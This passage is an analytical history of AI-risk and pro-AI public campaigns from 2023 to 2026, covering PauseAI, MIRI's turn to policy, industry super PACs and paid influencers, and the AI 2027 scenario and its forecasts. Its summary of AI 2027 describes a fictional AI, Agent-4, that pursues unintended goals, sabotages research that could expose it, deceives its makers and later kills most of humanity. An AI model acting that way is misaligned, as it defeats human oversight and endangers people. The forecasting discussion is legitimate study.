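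PauseAI also used a failed forecast. It said that the estimate in 2020 was that AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, and that GPT-4 had passed them in March 2023. The example is a vivid way to tell people they may have less time than they think, though forecasters who are wrong about exams can still be right about other things.

A summit did take place at Bletchley Park in England that November, with PauseAI protesting outside, but the timing doesn't show that the protesters caused it. ControlAI, another campaign group, concentrated on lobbying legislators, which needs far fewer supporters than a street movement but depends on politicians agreeing to listen.

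An open movement also has little control over who joins in. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that a man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home had been active on PauseAI's chat server. The group condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

### Why MIRI put the public before research

MIRI had given up most of its public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) reversed that decision, saying policy and communications would probably now take priority over research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

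In autumn 2023, the organisation had polled most of its researchers about when they expected AGI, using a definition from Metaculus. Most answered less than ten years, with a median of nine, but one answer of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that safety might take 30 years or more. If the median answer and the 30-year figure were both right, AGI would arrive about 21 years before anyone knew how to make it safe. A long halt might close that gap, but hiring a few more mathematicians would do little to narrow it.

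MIRI expected AI soon, and doubted its own research, well before 2023. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the main research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A global agreement looked even less achievable than a technical solution, so the organisation did not turn to politics then. The public's reaction in 2023 changed its mind. Yudkowsky's article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists responded to it more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking participants for their probability of doom.

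MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the change as growing pessimism about alignment combined with somewhat greater hope for agreements between governments. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best, and that regulators, government advisers and laboratory heads lacked good technical arguments more than the public lacked philosophical ones. She expected little from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter on the update argued that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure was little evidence of how hard the problem was. The commenter compared this to physicists' search for the ether, which went on for decades before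 Einstein made the ether unnecessary.

These criticisms matter because the strategy depends on alignment being slow. One defender of the strategy wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without this premise. Another commenter warned that if alignment seemed to improve over the next few years, whether or not it really had, the public might stop believing anything MIRI said about AI.

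That May, in a separate communications plan, MIRI (2024) named policymakers as its main audience. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians like to please voters. It planned to attract newcomers with articles, podcasts and interviews, then direct them to more lasting material such as a new website and a short popular book. It would leave protests to others and look for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already overstretched.

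In 2000 Yudkowsky had advised leaving out whatever would frighten a newcomer. MIRI now proposed to open with the most frightening part, that "misaligned" machines would kill everyone, including the listener's children. It said it was being blunt because other organisations already offered a milder version, audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and a mild message would not produce a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI expected any law that came out of the usual legislative bargaining to be too weak.

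This plan is in some tension with MIRI's distrust of ordinary politics, in which politicians act because voters want something and may pass the weakest law that satisfies them. MIRI needed politicians to understand the danger for themselves, but public pressure can get them to hold a hearing without making them understand it. As a more modest fallback, MIRI proposed that governments and laboratories build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development if they later decided to.

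### Whether to raise the alarm so early

In 2023, an American campaigner for a pause in AI development made the fullest case for addressing the public. She argued that people concerned about AI risk had worked almost entirely inside institutions, by advising officials or taking jobs at AI companies. In her view, this confused ordinary people, who could not see why someone who thought a machine might kill everyone would help build it. She also argued that outside pressure would strengthen the position of those working inside. For example, a company that feared its customers and legislators would be more willing to let independent testers examine its models.

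She preferred "Pause AI" to "Regulate AI" because regulation can take many conflicting forms, whereas a pause is hard to misunderstand. A pause also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which have to show that their systems are safe. Even clumsy regulation could delay AI development. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental impact assessment, and a similar delay would give someone who expects disastrous AI in five years about two-thirds more time.

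Her historical examples included votes for women, the campaign against drunk driving and Prohibition. These successes show that public campaigns can change laws, but not how often such campaigns fail. The United States also repealed Prohibition after 13 years. She acknowledged that a politician could make the issue partisan overnight by adopting the slogan, and the only protection she could suggest was a broad coalition.

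In the week after the pause letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the poll and found 51% support. In August 2023, a poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute found that 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to develop AI slowly and deliberately. In another poll, cited by the Center for AI Safety, 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future.

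These figures refuted the old assumption that the public would laugh at warnings about AI. They are weaker evidence that people would act on their concern, because few people will tell a pollster that they want a powerful technology developed hastily, and none of the questions measured how much the issue mattered to respondents compared with other issues.

Another researcher had warned earlier that year that the campaign might be succeeding too soon. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and possibly 20 or 30. In that case the public would spend the next few years enjoying the benefits of AI and suffering some ordinary harms, and by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The scientists and politicians who had endorsed it would lose credibility. When the danger became acute, people would remember the false alarm and be harder to persuade.

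This was a serious possibility according to the surveyed researchers' own forecasts. The same straight line between their 10% and 50% dates gives about a 22% chance of arrival by 2033, which leaves a 78% chance that the public would still be waiting after ten years. Most of MIRI's staff thought arrival within those ten years was more likely than not.

Several people replied that AI would keep producing impressive and unsettling results even if dangerous AI were 20 years away, so nobody would think the worry foolish. The researcher agreed that this was a strong counterargument. But someone else pointed out that impressive results might reassure people. If millions of people find a product useful every day and it has not hurt them, they have a good reason to ignore whoever predicted catastrophe.

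The researcher wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when transformative AI would arrive, that it might well be more than a decade off, and that preparation had to start anyway. This advice is honest but hard to follow in a news interview, and it makes a poor slogan for people who believe they have nine years. He also urged advocates not to antagonise researchers who studied AI's existing harms, because in five years those researchers might seem to have been right.

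### Marketing and distraction

Many of those researchers already distrusted the campaign, partly because they saw extinction warnings as marketing. A warning that a product might wipe out humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is what its makers want investors and customers to believe. The heads of three leading laboratories had signed a statement that required nothing of them, and they continued to develop AI. If frightened governments responded with expensive licences, large companies could afford them and small competitors could not. The warnings could be sincere and still help sell the product. PauseAI's own press release quoted Altman's fears as evidence of the danger.

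The Future of Life Institute replied that AI systems already competed with people at many tasks, that leading laboratories openly aimed to build AGI, and that no known law of nature prevented it. It added that it might be wrong, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. To defend their motives, advocates could point out that Yudkowsky had warned about badly designed AI in 2001, long before OpenAI existed, and that Hinton had left Google before signing the extinction statement.

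The marketing objection is weaker against the pause letter than against the statement, because a company gains little from a campaign to stop it training its next product. It may well benefit from a sentence that makes its technology sound powerful without calling for specific action.

The other objection was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models, but Bender and Gebru objected to the letter, arguing that regulators should deal with the harms that companies were already causing. Biased decisions and misinformation have victims now, and identifiable companies are responsible. Discussing what a future machine might want draws attention away from those companies. Legislators also have limited time, and a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not affect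 harmful products already on sale.

The institute answered that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive. It had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI, and several of the letter's demands, such as liability and auditing, would help people harmed by existing systems. The Center for AI Safety also said that governments should address both concerns. These replies answer the charge of indifference, but someone who cares about both problems can still draw attention away from one of them. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether extinction warnings have this effect.

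The two camps have since worked together at least once. In February 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, organised a march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. About 300 people took part, with equal numbers from each group. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI.

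## Campaigns for a favourable view of AI, 2023–2026

After the pause letter and the extinction statement, the best-known public message about advanced AI was a warning. Promoters first responded with essays about how AI could transform the world for the better. From August 2025 some of them also paid for advertisements, mostly about jobs, China and candidates' loyalty to their party.

### The optimists' essays

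*Effective accelerationism*, usually shortened to e/acc, began among pseudonymous posters on Twitter in 2022. The name mocks effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many risk advocates belong. The founders of e/acc argued from physics that the universe favours systems that capture and use energy well. They thought markets and intelligence were such systems, and that people should help them grow instead of trying to control them. They promised ever more energy and intelligence, without giving a date, and regarded slowing down as the main danger. They had no particular attachment to biological minds, so the growth they hoped for did not depend on humans staying in charge.

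Marc Andreessen brought a version of this view to a much larger audience in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he runs with Ben Horowitz. Fortune (2023) called it "effective-accelerationist". Andreessen promised perpetual growth, an "intelligence takeoff", cheap energy and a world population of 50 billion or more, also without dates. He listed "existential risk" among the names of what he called a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. He also turned the moral argument against risk advocates, reasoning that because AI could save lives, a pause would cause preventable deaths. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quotes him as calling such deaths "a form of murder".

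Andreessen's conclusion depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. But in a world of eight billion people, a 0.4% chance of extinction also amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. A one-year pause would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Andreessen thought there was no such risk, and in June 2023 had called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error.

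Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the danger more seriously in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He thought most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be, and said he focused on risks because they were the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. He had seldom described the benefits before, partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet. His main prediction, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, was that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought AI powerful enough to do this could arrive as early as 2026. If it did, medicine would reach a level between 2031 and 2036 that would otherwise be expected between 2076 and 2126.

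Amodei published a sequel about the dangers of AI in January 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he expected the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, and believed that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. He is hard to classify as either a promoter or a risk advocate, and his company sells the technology he was describing.

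In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started. He expected systems capable of original insights in 2026, thought useful robots might follow in 2027, and predicted abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He conceded that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought society would become rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before. He wanted to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He reassured readers that the change would feel gradual, because people quickly get used to wonders. Ray Kurzweil had similarly promised abundance and longer life in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeping the dates of 2029 and 2045 from his earlier campaign. He included a chapter on the dangers but remained optimistic.

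Amodei and Altman expected much of the transformation within about ten years. Kurzweil expected human-level AI within five years and the Singularity in two decades. A near date makes a promise more exciting, but it also helps the promoters' opponents, because a reader who comes to believe that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 has a new reason to worry about whether anyone can control it.

### Who paid for the advertising

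Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). It is a *super PAC*, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

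Leading the Future follows a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. A committee builds a large fund, gives some of it to allies in both parties and spends the rest against opponents, which gives other politicians a reason to avoid offending the industry. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

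In October 2025 the super PAC's organisers added a nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC would work on elections while the nonprofit advertised the industry's legislative agenda. The legal difference is useful to donors because a nonprofit of this type, unlike a super PAC, does not have to name them. It may also take part in elections, as long as that is not most of its work.

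Most of Build American AI's money is hard to trace. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. By August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $75 million to $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million together with its affiliates. Filings showed that Leading the Future alone had raised $25 million in the first quarter, and Transformer had found that it raised at least $50 million before that. Together these come to at least $75 million, in line with the tally that the research group OpenSecrets gave WYSU (2026) in June.

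Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, gives a higher figure of $125 million, which she attributes to Federal Election Commission filings. She also reports that the committee had paid out about $52 million, which would leave $73 million, but Stan reports that it finished the election with just over $20 million. A total of $75 million fits Stan's figure much better, since it would leave $23 million. The larger figures probably include pledges or money that went to affiliated groups.

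Innovation Council Action, another nonprofit, appeared in March 2026. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's White House, runs it. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* names David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as its champion. Its donors are not public. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* cites an NBC News report that the group offered Trump's supporters an alternative to Leading the Future, whose support for Democrats had annoyed the White House.

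Almost three months after the announcement, there was little sign of a $100 million campaign. Transformer could find no federal election spending by the group and no advertisements on Google or Meta. A YouTube video from the group had 15 views. The group could have spent money in ways that it did not yet have to disclose.

Meta preferred to have its own committees. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into a group that fights state AI laws and was putting another $65 million into two more groups, one for each party.

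### Half a million names for a dollar each

Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer concluded from Google's and Meta's public advertising records that the group had recruited most of them through paid advertising. The advertisements asked viewers to leave their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. By the beginning of March 2026, they had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views.

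At 500,000 names, that comes to between $1.00 and $1.20 each. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had grown to almost a million. If the group had bought no more advertising by then, the cost per name would have fallen to 50 or 60 cents, but it may well have bought more.

If every name came from an advertisement, the figures also imply one name for every 20 to 24 views. That rate is far higher than Yudkowsky's old estimate of one recruit per 1,000 readers, but he was counting people who would go on to help his cause, whereas these people only had to spend a few seconds filling in a web form.

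Build American AI's model letter to legislators asks them to "clear away unnecessary regulations", but some people on the list may want the opposite. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", and others called for a national standard without saying what it should contain, so someone who wanted strict federal rules could easily have signed up.

A list like this can be useful even if few of the people on it care much. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created a similar organisation called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates and arranged for supporters to contact Congress. Transformer argues that the group made a few executives' demands look like the wishes of ordinary voters, which politicians found harder to dismiss. Chris Lehane, whom many people credit with that strategy, now works for OpenAI.

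### Paid influencers

Build American AI also paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, which described a two-phase campaign. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars per video to warn that Chinese progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. Suggested scripts had them raise the subject while cooking or looking after children. Some posts carried an advertising label, but viewers could not always tell who was paying. Several creators refused because they did not want to make their posts about daily life political.

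Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation on X. Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so its evidence warrants some caution. Its investigator found more than 80 influencers who shared links that passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. Many of the final addresses contained the name of Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks or sign-ups. He identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

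This is good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, reasonable evidence that it paid the influencers, and weaker evidence about who hired the firm. One post was openly labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Some other campaigns promoted articles by a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action, which suggests a connection but does not prove that the group paid for the campaigns.

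The campaigns' messages conflicted. Some influencers defended the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, while the influencers WIRED reported on warned Americans about Chinese AI. Others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". A chipmaker can profit from selling to China, whereas an investor in American AI models may gain more from fear of Chinese competitors. Their paid supporters could all promote "American AI" in general terms and still support opposite policies. Risk advocates also funded creators, so viewers could see paid messages from either side.

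### From a transformed future to local benefits

In May 2026, Leading the Future and Build American AI were trying to interest voters in what AI could do for the economy. They thought people who used AI every day would be less receptive to predictions of doom, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Their own poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 52% expected AI's impact to be positive and 36% negative.

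By late summer, campaigners faced opposition from many people who lived near the huge data centres AI companies were building. On 31 August Build American AI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It combined advertising, research and local organising, and presented data centres as compatible with protecting families and the environment. The group praised the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, for requiring companies to pay for their own infrastructure. It hoped voters would accept construction if companies covered their costs, paid local taxes and gave communities a choice.

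Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, cites an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up sharply since March. People worried about a noisy building or a higher electricity bill have little reason to be comforted by a promise to cure disease in the 2030s, whereas the new campaign at least addressed their complaint.

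The public backlash probably explains this last change of message. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the industry had met more anger than either party expected. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, said that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centres.

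But the backlash cannot explain everything, because Leading the Future's network was already appealing to the need to beat China in the first advertisement it ran for a candidate, in December 2025. A more likely reason is that the advertisements had a different purpose from the essays. Amodei and Altman wanted readers to picture life after superintelligence, while Leading the Future wanted Congress to stop the states from writing their own AI rules. A voter could support that without believing in superintelligence or looking forward to it.

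Appeals to competition with China are also a clear case of framing, because they change the question from whether to build AI to who builds it. People who dislike AI may still prefer an American version to a Chinese one. The argument is that if someone will build it anyway, caution in the United States only helps China. Risk advocates had an answer in their calls for an international agreement, but it takes longer to explain than a slogan about winning.

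The optimists' favourite promise, that AI will do nearly everything people do, had another drawback because it is also a threat to anyone who lives on a wage. Altman had told his readers that whole classes of jobs would disappear. An advertiser trying to reassure workers in Ohio would hardly want to quote him, and it was safer to talk about construction jobs.

### The campaign for regulation

Some of the industry's money supported stronger regulation. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to help candidates who wanted stronger rules (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds one super PAC for each party and a third that supports both. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put its fundraising at $80 million,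 half of it from Anthropic.

Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that the money did not go towards elections. According to Koltai's figures, the nonprofit sent about $24 million to its super PACs, an amount that the other donors' contributions could have covered. But the condition matters less than it seems, because a donation that pays for a group's other work leaves more of its remaining money free for elections.

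Public First described its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Anthropic is itself a very large technology company. It disagreed with Leading the Future about who should write AI rules and how strict they should be. Neither network opposed AI or asked for the pause that many risk advocates wanted.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law. Leading the Future chose him as its first target when he was not a leading candidate for a seat in Congress, and Weigel reported that the attention helped his campaign. By the Democratic primary in June 2026, the group had spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan, while Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

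Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group had not gained an obvious ally. It is hard to know how much its advertisements contributed, because Bores lost even though his supporters outspent the group by almost two to one.

The victory also lost the group some support. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, OpenAI employees objected so strongly afterwards that Brockman abandoned a planned donation of another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Stan reports that in the same month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

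### Advertisements that left AI out

Koltai's study for the investigative organisation Bellingcat covered more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. She found that the advertisements often did not mention AI, whichever network had paid for them.

Leading the Future financed both Think Big and American Mission, which appealed to different parties' voters. Think Big told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", the movement that supports Trump. American Mission told voters in Texas that Chris Gober, a Republican, was a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 showing the Gober advertisement, whose closest reference to AI was a mention of investment in technology to "defeat China". Public First's super PACs likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, with advertisements suited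 to each party's voters.

This is a sensible way to win a primary, because voters care more about Trump than about which government regulates AI, but a poor way to change their minds about AI. The networks' spending totals therefore greatly overstate how much they spent on improving AI's reputation. Build American AI's issue advertisements and paid influencers matter more for that purpose than most of the super PACs' spending.

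Advertisements that do not ask voters to support light regulation also leave the winners free to disagree with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. McAdams also won, and called for "federal guardrails". Neither man had publicly promised to support light regulation.

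### The November 2026 elections

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own account, more than $63 million. By these figures, Leading the Future won 85% of its races for less money, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

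Among competitive general-election races, Leading the Future's network spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it supported the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives about $4.1 million. The Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, had called Graham "Data Center Darline". In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future paid for one of the few advertisements that discussed AI. It promoted the technology and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican senator it supported lost his seat.

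These defeats are weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether they were funded by Leading the Future or its rival, Public First. Public First had also spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who went on to lose. However, two Democrats it backed, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won House seats after writing major state AI laws.

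Votes on the data centres themselves are more informative, because party loyalty and a candidate's personality matter less. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the result does not represent the whole country. Still, the advertising had not produced the support the industry wanted in the places that voted.

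Leading the Future may not need that support in Congress to block federal AI regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means that 41 senators can block it. But a national law overriding the states would also need 60 votes. Until Congress passes one, states can go on enforcing laws like the one Bores wrote.

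## Short and shifting forecasts as a campaign argument, 2025–2026

The political advertisements of 2026 seldom mentioned superintelligence, but by then a video about its possible arrival in 2027 had passed ten million views. The video retold AI 2027, a *dated scenario* (a story of future AI development with events placed in named years) that five authors published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the group, had left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices. Eli Lifland held first place on a well-known forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had worked at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text, and the others credited him with "the fun parts".

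### A forecast written as a story

The authors wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up its own development in the story, and they considered their guesses much less reliable.

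The story follows an invented company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 AI assistants are on sale but unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AI helps its researchers work 50% faster. Late that year, jobs for junior programmers become scarce and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. (The real London march of February 2026 drew about 300.) In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and by June the company is making about a year's progress in algorithms every month. In September its newest system, Agent-4, turns out to have goals its makers did not intend and to be sabotaging research that might expose it. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*.

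The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee of officials and executives keeps Agent-4 running because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Its successors win everyone's trust, make a false peace between the United States and China, and kill almost all of humanity in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build less capable systems whose reasoning people can read.

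In AI 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak, putting it at the top of Gallup's list for the first time. The committee has two reasons for slowing down, public pressure and its own fear of the system. In the race ending, most Americans favour talks with China, but the government keeps racing. AI 2027 was meant to encourage a broad public conversation, but it does not assume that an alarmed public would get the policies it wanted.

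They said they were trying to predict the future accurately and denied trying to bring about what they described. They thought slowing down was the better of the two choices but did not recommend everything in the slowdown ending.

A story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is still valuable.

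The title caused a different misunderstanding. Someone who knew only the title could easily have thought the authors were sure of the date. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 11% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 26%, and the median is in 2029, when the total passes 50%.

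### Readers in politics and viewers on YouTube

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* and asked him how fast the AI revolution was really happening. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) ran under a headline about "Total A.I. Domination" in 2027. Vice-President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Yoshua Bengio had also recommended the scenario.

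It is less clear what politicians took from the scenario. The critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* thought that most readers had treated it as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The critic also argued that if the aim was to make the White House consider a pause, the scenario had failed. A defender answered that Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was remarkable that Vance would even discuss a pause. Vance's remark shows that the scenario reached him, but it is poor evidence that he changed his mind.

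The plot lends itself to the reading about China, because Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models and China's progress is the main argument against stopping. A reader who doesn't believe that an AI would turn on its makers will see only a thriller about losing a race. Some politicians told similar stories independently of Kokotajlo. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which an AI army hunts the last humans (U.S. Congress, 2025). He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and said this nightmare should be a "wake-up call" for Congress.

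The careers charity 80,000 Hours took the scenario to a far larger audience in July 2025, when Floyd (2025) retold it in a YouTube video, *We're not ready for superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join a conversation about fast AI progress. The charity had expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Messinger (2025) reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that by December it had 8.9 million views and people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching it.

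80,000 Hours put the direct cost at about $50,000, plus some 450 hours of staff time, so each view cost a little over half a cent before salaries. Luke Muehlhauser once guessed that MIRI would need 20,000 pamphlets to gain one useful supporter. Nobody has published how many supporters the views actually brought in, but if a view were as effective as a pamphlet, 8.9 million views would bring in about 445 supporters at roughly $110 each.

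The average view lasted about nine minutes, so many viewers must have left before the end, where the video suggested what they could do. One person who finished it commented on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that it felt like being told by environmentalists that everyone would die by 2030. The viewer felt dread and helplessness, and pointed out that many students watching would not graduate until after 2027. Another critic complained that the video left out essential caveats. The scenario depended heavily on its authors' intuitions, and some reviewers thought their forecasting model would have produced early dates whatever the data.

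### Dates that moved both ways

According to Lifland, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later. By around the end of 2025, he expected an *automated coder* in late 2029, and Lifland expected one in early 2032. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

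In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, gives new medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Their dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Most of the reasons concerned METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR had published a new version of its test, and recent models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now estimated that task length doubled every four months, and Lifland every four and a half months. Both had previously assumed five and a half. On a simple extrapolation, ten doublings would take 40 months at Kokotajlo's new rate, down from 55 at the old one.

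Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings of task length, so at four months per doubling, this change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The new threshold was a judgement about what coding requires, and a forecaster less impressed by the model could reasonably have kept the old one.

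Two other pieces of evidence came from business. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some company researchers the group respected also kept predicting even earlier automation, but the group gave their views little weight.

The scenario provided a rough check on the new date. It had placed a superhuman coder 23 months after publication, and the group estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the coder would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. In August, AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

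Other forecasters gave very different dates, partly because they were forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, on "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | October 2027, at one reading |
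| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible, because an automated coder could exist years before a machine that replaces surgeons. But Kokotajlo's group expects AI to match top experts at nearly everything fairly soon after the automated coder, while the institute's median expert expects nothing comparable for decades.

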